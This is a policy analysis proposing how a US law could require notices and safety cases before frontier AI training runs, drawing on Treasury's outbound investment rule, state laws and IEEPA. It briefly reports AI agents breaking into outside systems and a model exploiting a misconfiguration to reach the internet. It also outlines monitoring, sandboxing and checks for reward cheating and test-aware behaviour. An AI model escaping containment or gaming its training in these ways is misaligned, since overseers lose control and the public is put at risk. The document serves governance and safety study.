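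The parent also has to receive the counts in time. The Gulf run performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and passes the 10^26 threshold on day 29. A quarterly report would reach the Delaware parent when the run was over, and even a monthly one could arrive too late. Weekly counts would give the parent several warnings before day 29.

### A partner that refuses to disclose its chip count

Suppose the Delaware corporation owes the full duty because it owns 49 per cent of a Gulf laboratory and has a contractual veto over the laboratory's computing budget. A state fund owns the rest and operates the data centre. The fund refuses to disclose how many chips the laboratory will use, calling the number a state secret. The corporation has seen the budget, which sets aside $300 million for computing, and its engineers helped design a model with 500 billion active parameters that will train on 50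 trillion tokens.

The chip count hardly matters on these facts. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the budget buys 120 million chip-hours, enough for 1.7 × 10^26 operations. The run could stay below the 10^26 threshold only if the laboratory paid more than about $4.30 an hour or used its chips inefficiently. An independent estimate from the model's design gives 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Because both estimates exceed the threshold, the corporation is aware of a high probability that the run is covered. It has inquired enough and should start on the safety case.

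The corporation would know much less if the fund supplied the chips free of charge, which would leave no price in the budget, and kept the training plan to itself. Its inquiry should then include:

- a written request for the planned number of operations and the site's power capacity;
- a warranty that the run will stay below 10^26, with a right to inspect the logs;
- a search of planning permits, chip export announcements and the laboratory's job advertisements.

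If the fund gives the warranty but refuses inspection, the corporation should not rely on the warranty, because the fund has withheld the evidence that could support it. Under Treasury's test, the refusal would be a warning sign to weigh with the other facts. A safety law could go further and presume that a run is covered if a partner with control rights cannot obtain the count. The partner could rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a power supply too small for a covered run.

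This presumption would be harsh on an investor, who might have to abandon a lawful deal, but it is fairer to a partner that negotiated a veto and could have negotiated access to the logs at the same time. If the partner cannot learn enough to write a safety case, it can use the veto. A minority partner without control rights would not have to inquire.

### A run that outgrows its forecast

In this case, the Delaware corporation itself trains a model in the Gulf on 30,000 chips. It forecasts 8 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold, and prepares no safety case. The chips perform about 1.04 × 10^24 operations a day.

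| Day | Event | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | Planned end, and management extends the run because the model is still improving | 8 × 10^25 |
| 87 | Ten days remain before the threshold | 9 × 10^25 |
| 97 | The run passes the threshold | 1 × 10^26 |
| 116 | Training ends | 1.2 × 10^26 |

What the corporation knew on day 77 depends on what management decided. If management approved another 39 days, the run became substantially certain to cross the threshold, and the corporation had actual knowledge from that moment. The definition of a covered training run depends on what the developer expects, so the duty would start with the revised plan, 20 days before the run crossed the threshold. If management approved only another ten days and then extended the run again, the regulator should look at the whole series of decisions.

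The original forecast also needs checking. It left room for an overrun of 25 per cent. If six of the corporation's last ten runs had exceeded their forecasts by more than that, the corporation was aware from the start of a high probability that this run would too, whatever figure it wrote in the plan.

A developer that forecasts carelessly might fall outside the wording of the 2024 rule. Under section 850.216, actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability both cover future events, but reason to know covers only a fact's "existence". A developer that never compared its forecast with past runs may not have been aware that the new run was likely to exceed it. Treasury could reply that the past overruns were existing facts, but a safety law should close the gap by extending reason to know to future events that a reasonable inquiry would have shown to be likely.

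A sufficient inquiry would consist of a written forecast with its assumptions, a comparison with the developer's earlier runs, and an automatic count of operations during training. The software should alert a named manager at 9 × 10^25 operations and stop the job before 10^26 unless the safety case is ready. Ten days would seldom be enough to write a safety case from scratch, so a developer whose forecast comes this close to the threshold would be wise to start earlier or accept that the run may have to pause.

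### A landlord with only an electricity meter

An American company owns a data centre in Norway and leases a hall to a Singaporean company, which installs its own chips. The landlord cannot see the chips or the software. The landlord's meter shows a steady draw of 60 megawatts for 90 days.

The landlord can roughly estimate the tenant's computing capacity from the hall's power. If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the hall contains about 43,000 chips. At the speed assumed for the Gulf run, they could perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. But the tenant might have newer chips that do more work with the same power, or it might be running finished models for customers or training dozens of small ones. Steady demand day and night fits a large training run better than a service that customers use less at night, but it doesn't prove which one the tenant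 is running.

The meter also cannot show whether the tenant has an American parent or whether a safety case exists. The landlord is only a supplier and owes no safety case of its own. The landlord's knowledge would matter if the law also banned helping a developer evade the duty, as a counterpart to the 2024 rule's provision on evasion and causing violations.

Before signing the lease, the landlord should ask who will control the chips, whether an American company owns or directs the tenant, and whether anyone plans a training run above the threshold. The landlord should get written answers and a promise to correct them if plans change, then check the answers against public company records. If the tenant says it will only serve customers but metered power demand later stays flat for 90 days, it would be reasonable for the landlord to ask one more question. The landlord should not have to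 enter the data hall or inspect software.

If a customer refuses to answer, or asks to divide the power contract among several new companies, the landlord should insist on an explanation before it supplies the power. A knowledge standard alone doesn't create a general duty on data centres to check their customers, so any such duty would have to come from a separate provision.

Treasury's objection to a safe harbour is weaker here than it was for investments, since the same few questions apply to every lease of this kind. *OFAC FAQ 1176*, sanctions guidance from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), is a suitable model. It lets companies reasonably rely on what customers tell them in the ordinary course of business, unless they know or have reason to know that it is wrong. One commentary describes this as a sort of soft safe harbour. A landlord that asked the fixed questions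 and saw no warning signs could rely on the answers in the same way.

Cloud companies that rent out their own chips know more. They know the number of chips and the length of the lease, so they can calculate the largest training run a customer could carry out. They should ask about any lease large enough for a run above the threshold, even if they cannot see what the customer does with the chips.

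### Whether the standard rewards ignorance

A pure knowledge test imposes duties only on those who know the relevant facts, so a cautious parent company might prefer not to ask about them. Treasury's standard largely removes the advantage of not asking, because an investor cannot escape its duties by failing to inquire, and purposeful avoidance of the facts counts against it.

A corporation can still gain some advantage by not asking, since failing to inquire is not itself a violation. If the Delaware corporation never asks its subsidiary about a run and the run stays at 9 × 10^25, the corporation faces no liability. If the run passes the threshold, the regulator still has to show what a proper inquiry would have uncovered. If a foreign partner would have refused to answer any questions, the corporation can argue that asking would have made no difference, and the regulator may find this hard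 to disprove.

The standard can also discourage voluntary monitoring. A landlord that installs equipment able to tell training from other work learns more about its tenants, which makes it easier to hold liable than a landlord whose old meter shows less.

A safety law can correct both problems by requiring specific inquiries. A parent that fails to obtain weekly counts from a subsidiary with, say, more than 10,000 chips would breach the law even if no run came near the threshold. A landlord would have to ask a fixed set of questions, and extra monitoring would not expose it to liability unless it ignored what it found. This would add some paperwork, mostly for companies that already keep such records for billing.

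### Strict liability for the developer

The developer could face a simpler rule of strict liability, under which it breaks the law if its run passes 10^26 operations and it has no safety case, whatever it knew or believed. Strict liability is appropriate here because the developer controls the run and can stop it, and because a regulator would not have to work out what managers in another country were thinking.

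Sanctions law suggests that the practical difference between strict liability and a knowledge standard may be smaller than it looks. According to a commentary on *OFAC FAQ 45*, a US bank that gives a cashier's check to a sanctioned person technically violates the law under strict liability. But OFAC appears to act only if it thinks the bank had reason to know, which it generally finds whenever the bank's inquiry was inadequate. Both standards then depend on the quality of the inquiry, but under strict liability a company has to rely on the agency choosing not to act.

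That would be unfair to a landlord or a minority partner, who could break the law through a run they couldn't see or stop. Landlords might respond by refusing all AI tenants with American connections. The standard should therefore depend on how much control a person has over the run and how much access they have to the count.

| Person | Proposed standard | Required inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strict liability for passing the threshold without a safety case | Written forecast and automatic count |
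| Majority parent | The subsidiary's knowledge counts as the parent's | Weekly counts, compared with chip invoices |
| Partner with control rights but no majority | Reason to know, with a presumption if the other side withholds the count | Request for figures, warranty and access to logs |
| American executive who directs a foreign developer's run | Reason to know | Review of the forecast before approval |
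| Landlord or cloud company | Reason to know, with a safe harbour | Fixed questions and attention to warning signs |

Strict liability should begin only when the run crosses the threshold. If the corporation made an honest and careful forecast of 8 × 10^25, it did nothing wrong by starting without a safety case. It would break the law on day 97, when it let the run continue past the threshold. The knowledge test would still determine whether the corporation needed a safety case at the start, because that depends on what it expected or should have expected.

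The main argument against strict liability is that it punishes honest mistakes. A developer might count 9.8 × 10^25 operations while the regulator's method gives 1.03 × 10^26. The law can deal with most such cases by prescribing a counting method and accepting its result.

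## Turning notification and prohibition into safety duties

Besides establishing who is responsible for a training run and what they must know about it, a law has to specify what they must do. A drafter can turn the 2024 rule's notification requirement into a requirement that developers file a notice before training, and its prohibition into a ban that lifts once the developer has made its safety case.

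### What investors file now

An investor files electronically, within 30 days of completing a notifiable deal. Under section 850.405, the U.S. Department of the Treasury requires:

- a contact person, the investor's ultimate owner and a chart of its group, including any controlled foreign entities;
- the deal's commercial purpose, type, value and completion date;
- the shares, votes and board seats that the investor's group now holds, and any options to invest more;
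- the target company's owners, directors and managers;
- the target's activities on the technical lists, with the known uses and users of its products;
- the investor's reasons for concluding that the rule covers the deal.

An investor that cannot supply a required piece of information must explain why and describe its attempts to get it. The chief executive or another designated officer signs a certification that the filing is accurate and complete. The investor keeps a copy for ten years, along with supporting papers such as pitch decks, investment agreements and due diligence files. If it discovers a material error after filing, it has 30 days to tell Treasury. The 2026 proposal would require more data in each notification, according to the National Law Review.

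A separate deadline applies to investors who learn the relevant facts only after a deal. Suppose a fund buys shares in a Chinese software company on 1 March and learns on 10 June that the company had already trained a notifiable AI model. The fund must file by 10 July. It must say what it learned and when, why it did not know earlier, and what checks it made before buying. The same deadline applies if the fund learns that the deal was prohibited. Filing does not stop Treasury from finding that the fund knew the facts when it bought the shares.

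### Why a report after training comes too late

A 30-day delay in reporting an investment does little harm, because Treasury mainly uses notifications to learn about the market and adjust its policy. But suppose the Gulf run begins on 1 June 2028 and the developer must report it within 30 days of completion. The run passes 10^26 operations on 29 June and ends on 29 August, so the report is due on 28 September. By then the model has existed for a month, and anyone who broke into the data centre during the summer could already have copied its weights.

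A model can also cause harm while it is still in training. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Tests shortly before release can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its pre-deployment evaluations missed and that appeared only when staff began using a long-running model internally.

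OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), whereas Treasury's filing deadline is 30 days. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, OpenAI's staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Shortening Treasury's deadline would not solve the problem, because no government office could react within half an hour. The alarms and the people who respond to them have to be in place when training starts, and the law has to require a check of this in advance.

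### The lower tier: notice before training

The lower tier would apply to every training run above 10^25 operations, the level already suggested for a short report. The developer would file a notice at least 30 days before training begins. Treasury already lets investors file before a deal closes, if they update the filing when the facts change materially, but a safety law would make early filing compulsory.

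Much of Treasury's form can stay, with different contents:

| Treasury's notification | Notice of a training run |
|---|---|
| Contact person | Two named managers who can stop the run, at least one of them reachable at any hour |
| Chart of the investor's group | Chart linking the developer, its parents and any partner with control rights |
| Type and purpose of the deal | Stages of training planned, and any earlier model whose weights the developer will use |
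| Value and completion date | Planned operations, number of chips, and start and end dates |
| Target company, its owners and managers | Address of the site, its operator and the operator's owners |
| Known end uses and end users | First planned internal use, and who will be able to copy the weights |
| No counterpart | Security measures, evaluations with their dates, and results that would make the developer pause |

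For the Gulf run, the Delaware parent can order its subsidiary to end the job, but the local operator controls the power supply and access to the building. The notice's entry on stopping should therefore state who can stop the run remotely, who can do so on site, and whether local law lets the government demand access to the machines. Preparing the notice a month before training would also show the parent which of these questions it cannot yet answer.

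An American chief executive at the French-owned laboratory in Paris would file the same notice. Her employer might not let her disclose the security details, so she would need the option, which Treasury's rule gives filers, of explaining why information is missing from the notice.

The developer would have to update the notice before moving the run, changing its operator, replacing the managers who can stop it, or raising the planned number of computing operations by more than a tenth. It would have to report any theft of weights, or any escape by the model from its assigned computing environment, within 24 hours. Treasury's 30-day deadline would suit a closing report on the number of operations used, the evaluation results and the location of every copy of the weights.

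The deadline for reporting facts learned late has to be much shorter than Treasury's 30 days. In the example of the run that outgrew its forecast, management approved an extension on day 77 and the run passed 10^26 operations on day 97. Under Treasury's deadline, the developer could have waited until day 107, ten days after the run crossed the threshold. Three days would be enough, because the developer already has the figures. Treasury's requirement to explain why the facts weren't known sooner is worth keeping, since a regulator could use the explanations to identify developers whose forecasts are regularly too low.

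Records should include the computer logs and the full results of each evaluation. It is reasonable to keep these for ten years, but the law should not require the developer to keep every intermediate copy of the weights, because each copy could be stolen. The notice also creates a security risk, since a government file listing the sites and defences of the largest training runs would interest any foreign intelligence service. The developer should therefore describe its security only in outline in the notice and let inspectors read the details on site.

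### Evidence of safety has to come from elsewhere

A regulator learns from a notice that a run is coming, but the notice does not show that the run is acceptably safe. The 2024 rule has no provision to copy for this, because an investor has to classify a deal but does not have to prove that it is safe.

Safety engineering supplies the missing element, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system, but before training there is no model to deploy or test. A safety case for training therefore has to address the training process: whether the computing environment can contain the model, and whether staff would notice dangerous behaviour and could stop the run in time.

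OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is the closest available model. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. They divide the technical argument into three parts:

- **Alignment training.** The developer checks data and scoring programs for flaws that would reward bad behaviour, such as letting a model obtain a high score by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
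- **Containment.** The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted privileges. Staff keep attacking the sandbox and the systems around it to find weaknesses, and they store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Software looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

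Someone other than the safety case's author then checks the argument for weaknesses, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the whole file, and each can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the safety case.

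A law could copy the dissent report and the pause plan almost unchanged. A regulator with a small staff would learn a lot from the developer's own best objections. The individual vetoes are harder to copy, because a foreign subsidiary may have no chief scientist, and an executive who depends on the company for pay and promotion may hesitate to use one. The law could instead require an officer of the US parent to sign the safety case, as Treasury requires for notifications.

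These remain one company's guidelines, and OpenAI presents full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI reported that it now uses safety cases, trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to internal use or release. In October, according to Singh, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A regulator should therefore require outsiders to test a developer's containment before accepting the developer's description of it.

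Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to impose duties at this stage too. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines principles for US legislation. Developers would assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model, when they start to use it internally and when they release it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Authorities could block training as well as release. Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successor. That wait could apply to a model trained abroad, but it limits how the developer uses a finished model, so it belongs in the safety case for internal use.

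OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar within hours. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but they do not specify how to enforce this or what role governments would have.

### What the state laws require

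Existing state laws focus on published policies and model releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, which matter during and soon after training. But developers do not have to announce a particular training run in advance or get approval for it.

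OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, shows how one company reads the law. The framework's risk assessments cover models deployed externally and, "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A model still in training would usually fall outside both groups.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, without specifying where the training must happen. Its wording therefore covers a training run that the Delaware corporation itself conducts in the Gulf, provided that California has authority over the company.

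New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting serious safety incidents. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Under that wording, a model trained in the Gulf would be covered once New Yorkers could use it, but not while its developer used it only internally and outside New York.

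A federal duty could use the risk categories and incident reporting requirements in these laws, so that developers would not have to write the same material twice. It would have to add a requirement that developers submit the notice and the safety case before training.

### The upper tier: no run without a safety case

A covered training run, one above 10^26 operations in total or 10^24 on biological sequences, would need a safety case as well as a notice. The core of the provision could read:

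1. No developer may conduct a covered training run, and no US parent may permit one, without a safety case for the current stage. The stages are pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use and release.
2. The safety case must argue, with evidence, that the developer can contain the model, detect dangerous behaviour, stop the run within a stated time and protect the weights at the actual site.
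3. It must include a dissent report and the developer's reply.
4. It must list the findings that would invalidate it, and the developer must pause if one of them occurs.

Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text without using tools or acting on other computers. The safety case for this stage can therefore focus on the risk of theft and on forecasting what the model will be able to do. During reinforcement learning, the model may run code and pursue goals for hours, so the argument about containment becomes much more important.

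This is a conditional ban, but some legislators want an unconditional one. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". That would resemble Treasury's prohibited tier more closely, but it would not specify how a developer must carry out a training run that is still legal.

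The drafter has to decide whether filing the safety case is enough or whether the regulator must also accept it. If filing is enough, the developer could start after a fixed wait of, say, 45 days unless the regulator objected. US merger law similarly requires companies to report large mergers in advance and wait, usually for 30 days, while the authorities decide whether to investigate further.

| | Filed | Filed and accepted |
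|---|---|---|
| Delay | A fixed wait | The same wait if the regulator is punctual, longer if it has a backlog |
| Work for the regulator | It can choose which cases to examine closely | It must examine every case |
| Burden of proof | The regulator must find a fault to stop the run | The developer must convince the regulator |
| Likely failure | A weak case goes unread | Cases queue, or staff approve them without proper review |

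At $2.50 per chip-hour, the Gulf cluster costs $6 million a day. If the chips stood idle for the whole 45-day wait, the delay would cost $270 million, half the computing cost of the run. A developer can avoid most of this cost by filing before its lease begins or by using the chips for other work. But if the regulator missed its deadline by a month, the delay could still cost the company $180 million, and the company, the Gulf government and several members of Congress would complain to the regulator.

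**Capacity.** Suppose developers file safety cases for 40 covered runs a year and five reviewers spend six weeks on each. That takes 1,200 person-weeks, or about 27 full-time reviewers. A deeper review needs far more people. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. At that rate, 40 runs a year would need more than 90 full-time reviewers for this question alone.

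A regulator could rely on organisations such as Apollo for part of the work if the law gave them better access. thezvi argues that Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A safety law should let assessors report such information directly to the regulator, even if they cannot publish it.

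**Burden of proof.** A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in 2026 put the burden of proof on the government. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

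Such a test could not work before training. The government would have to prove an imminent risk from a model that nobody had built, using information that only the developer had. Amodei's later proposal comes closer to what the upper tier needs. As Gupta describes it in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, it would prevent companies from training increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards.

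If the whole burden of proof falls on the developer, a hostile regulator could reject every safety case for uncertainty alone, because nobody can fully prove how a future model will behave. The law should therefore require the developer to show only that its precautions suit the forecast capabilities and that staff can stop the run if the forecast is wrong.

It would be better to use both versions. For pretraining, a filed case and a 45-day wait should be enough. For reinforcement learning, the regulator should have to accept the case in writing. It can review the case while pretraining continues, so this would add no further delay if the regulator finishes on time. One weakness is that the developer will have spent $360 million by the end of a 60-day pretraining stage, which will make it hard for the regulator to refuse the next step. The regulator should therefore raise any doubts about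 the site or the containment plan during the first review, when the developer can still change them cheaply.

### Two Treasury procedures as models for approval

The national-interest exemption in section 850.502 is the part of the 2024 rule closest to a licence. The investor submits a signed certification and its own analysis of how the deal would affect the United States. Treasury consults the Commerce and State Departments and may consider supply chains, defence production and technological leadership. If Treasury agrees, a senior official signs a written exemption, which may carry binding conditions.

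Three features are well suited to accepting a safety case: the applicant must make the argument, the decision is in writing, and the regulator can attach conditions. For the Gulf run, the regulator might approve reinforcement learning only if the model had no internet access and an outside team had tested the sandbox first. Conditions would let the regulator approve a sound plan with one weak part instead of rejecting the whole plan.

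The national interest test should not carry over to a safety law. It could justify approving a badly contained run because a rival country was ahead, or refusing a safe one for diplomatic reasons. If Congress wants to allow emergency overrides, the President should have to issue them separately, so that the regulator's safety finding stays on record. The law also needs a deadline for the regulator, which the exemption procedure does not set for Treasury. If the 45 days passed without an answer on reinforcement learning, a senior official should have to decide the case within another ten days. Approving it automatically would reward developers for filing when the office was busiest.

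Under the 2026 proposal, investors could ask for non-binding feedback only once a deal's terms were binding. A developer needs such feedback earlier, before it commits to a site, because it cannot easily move 100,000 chips afterwards. A safety regulator should therefore comment on draft plans, while making clear that its comments are not approval and that the final case may still fail.

Treasury's planned anonymised guidance might be an even more useful model for safety cases, since few people have written a safety case for AI training. The regulator could publish summaries of arguments it had accepted or rejected, leaving out the developer's name and the security details. But so few companies train at this scale that readers might often guess whose case it was.

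### A timetable for the Gulf run

The dates below assume that the law is in force, that the regulator answers on time, and that the Gulf developer spends 60 days on pretraining and 30 on reinforcement learning.

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| January | The Delaware parent discusses a draft plan with the regulator before the subsidiary signs the lease |
| 2 April | The parent files the notice and the safety case for pretraining |
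| 17 May | The 45-day wait ends without an objection |
| 1 June | Pretraining begins |
| 16 June | The parent files the safety case for reinforcement learning |
| 29 June | The run passes 10^26 operations |
| 31 July | The regulator's answer is due, and reinforcement learning begins if it accepts the case |
| 29 August | Training ends |
| 28 September | The parent files the closing report |

The parent files two weeks earlier than it has to, which leaves time to answer questions before 1 June. If the duty had copied Treasury's deadline, the government would not have learned of the run until the last date in the table.

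The parent would also need a safety case before staff used the finished model for ordinary work, and another before release. By then it could test the model instead of relying on forecasts. If the tests showed much stronger abilities than the parent had predicted, the regulator should take that underestimate into account when reviewing the parent's next forecast as well as this model.

### Would developers leave the United States?

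Developers might leave to avoid duties this heavy. Moving only the chips would not exempt a developer, so it would have to move its parent company and management abroad.

The cost of writing a safety case is unlikely to justify such a move. If 20 people at $500,000 a year each worked on the Gulf case for six months, they would cost $5 million, about 1 per cent of the computing bill. Unpredictable delay is a stronger reason to move, since a few idle weeks could cost more than the compliance staff. A legislature worried about departures should therefore fund enough reviewers before it considers weakening what a safety case must contain.

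The largest developers have asked for regulation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) states OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements. Such statements commit companies to little, and large companies can bear the cost of rules more easily than new competitors can. Self-imposed delays are better evidence. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. That is about as long as the 45-day wait proposed here. But a company can end a delay it chose itself, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would respond to a delay that a regulator controlled.

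The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei would respond to foreign competition by combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres and strong protection for model weights. These measures might stop Chinese developers from gaining ground while American ones wait for approval, but they would do little to keep an American developer from moving to an allied country with plenty of chips and no comparable law.

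The objection is strongest for companies that do not exist yet. An established laboratory has staff, customers and investors in the United States, but founders choosing where to incorporate could easily pick London or Abu Dhabi. A threshold of 10^26 operations delays the problem, because a new company can work for some time before it plans a run that large, but its founders would still know that the duty was coming. Nobody has measured how many founders would leave for this reason, so Congress should have the regulator track where new developers incorporate and adjust the waiting periods if many start to go abroad.

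## Legal authority, checking and penalties

A regulator can demand a safety case only if a statute authorises it to. The 2024 rule rests on IEEPA, which presidents use mainly for sanctions. A president who wanted safety duties quickly might try to use IEEPA too, because doing so needs no vote in Congress.

### Whether IEEPA covers the Gulf run

IEEPA lets the President regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, if the person or the property is subject to US jurisdiction. The Treasury relied on this power for the 2024 rule. The statute also lets the President regulate the use of such property and demand reports before, during or after a transaction. Before using these powers, he must declare a national emergency after finding an unusual and extraordinary threat to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States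 that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

The Gulf run easily meets the property condition, because a local operator owns the chips and the subsidiary that leases them is a foreign company. If the Delaware corporation instead bought the chips and ran them from a Gulf branch, no foreigner would have an interest in them, though a foreigner might still own the building. A duty under IEEPA would therefore depend partly on who owned the equipment, which does not affect how dangerous the model is.

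The condition about the threat is harder to meet. The 2024 rule responds to China's development of military and surveillance technology, which is plainly a foreign threat. In the Gulf run, an American company creates the hazard with American money and staff. The government could argue that foreign spies might steal the weights from a foreign site. That argument would support security rules, but it would hardly support a requirement to test whether the model could help an American customer build a biological weapon.

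IEEPA also bars the President from using it to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials, except material that export control or espionage laws cover. A commenter on the draft 2024 rule argued that this exemption ruled out the whole programme, because Treasury was really regulating access to expertise and professional networks. Treasury replied that the rule regulates only covered transactions, not advice, and section 850.503 excludes any conduct that IEEPA exempts.

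Treasury's reply works less well for a training run. During training, the regulator could attach the duty to the lease of the chips, which is a transaction. But the finished product is a set of files, and sending them to California or publishing them looks much like an import or export of information. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked IEEPA restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer would cite those rulings against any attempt to require a safety case for release.

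### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court limited IEEPA in another field, holding in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight" and that no earlier president had read the statute that way, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the opinion rests mainly on the difference between regulating and taxing, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

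The ruling does not forbid a safety case requirement, because a safety case is not a tax. It also does not affect the legal basis of the 2024 rule, which regulates transactions and raises no revenue. The ruling would be directly relevant if a regulator used IEEPA to charge developers a fee for each chip-hour.

The reasoning is a broader obstacle. In a part of the opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts looked for clear authorisation from Congress before accepting a power of such economic importance. Three justices cannot bind the lower courts, but a licensing system for American companies' research would be as new a use of IEEPA as the tariffs were. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would probably sue. The tariffs stayed in effect until the final decision because the lower courts paused their own rulings against them, according to the Congressional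 Research Service (2026). A safety rule could similarly operate for many months before a court struck it down, and nobody could plan around it with confidence.

### The COINS Act and the survey power

Congress has given Treasury firmer authority, but only over investment. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Investments* (2026), section 4581 of title 50, lets Treasury prohibit a US person, "including its controlled foreign entities", from knowingly engaging in certain transactions in prohibited technologies. This wording seems to allow duties on the foreign subsidiary itself, which the 2024 rule avoids. A drafter could borrow the wording, but doing so would create more conflict with foreign law.

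The Act's list of covered transactions ends with a catch-all for any other transaction that the Secretary of the Treasury identifies (section 4589, Counsel Stack's copy). Treasury could hardly apply this to the Gulf run, because the Act is about investment in foreign businesses tied to countries of concern, and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more of the same kind. Even on a generous reading, Treasury could only ban the run or require notification of it, because the Act does not allow it to demand evidence of safety.

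The U.S. Code's *Rule of construction* (2025), section 4586, provides that nothing in the Act's new programme negates the President's emergency authority under IEEPA.

The survey power in the Defense Production Act, on which Commerce based its 2024 reporting proposal, is better suited to requiring notice of training. It lets the government use questionnaires and subpoenas to collect information about the defence industrial base, even when there is no emergency and no foreign property is involved. Commerce could ask a US developer where it plans to train and what its tests have found.

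But Commerce could not use this power to order a developer to write a safety case or wait for approval. The maximum punishment for wilfully refusing to answer is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, and the fine is trivial compared with the cost of the Gulf run. A developer might also argue that a permanent reporting duty is not a survey, and no court appears to have decided this. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers every few years.

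| Proposed duty | IEEPA | COINS Act | Survey power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | Possible if foreign property is involved | No | Probably, for US developers |
| Safety case before training | Doubtful | No | No |
| Regulator's approval, or an order to pause | Doubtful | Only as a ban on a covered investment | No |
| Safety case before release | Probably not | No | No |

The government could start collecting notices without Congress, but it needs a new statute to require safety cases, impose a waiting period or refuse a training run. That statute should say that it applies to conduct abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that a law applies only within the United States. Developers might still object on constitutional grounds that compulsory safety cases and limits on publishing weights restrict free speech, that inspections are unreasonable searches, and that vague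 duties deny individuals fair notice.

### Penalties for investors

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. Treasury raised the fixed sum from $368,136 in January 2025 to account for inflation, according to its *Notice Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty*, and Mondaq still listed it as $377,700 in October 2026.

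Twice the value of Amidi's investment was only $184,956, so the fixed sum was the maximum penalty. The $200,000 penalty was 53 per cent of that maximum. Treasury has said little about how it chose the amount (WilmerHale, *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026). Its enforcement guidance lists relevant factors but not how much weight each one carries. They include the harm to national security, whether anyone acted wilfully or hid information, the seniority of the people who knew, and how well the company cooperated (Mondaq).

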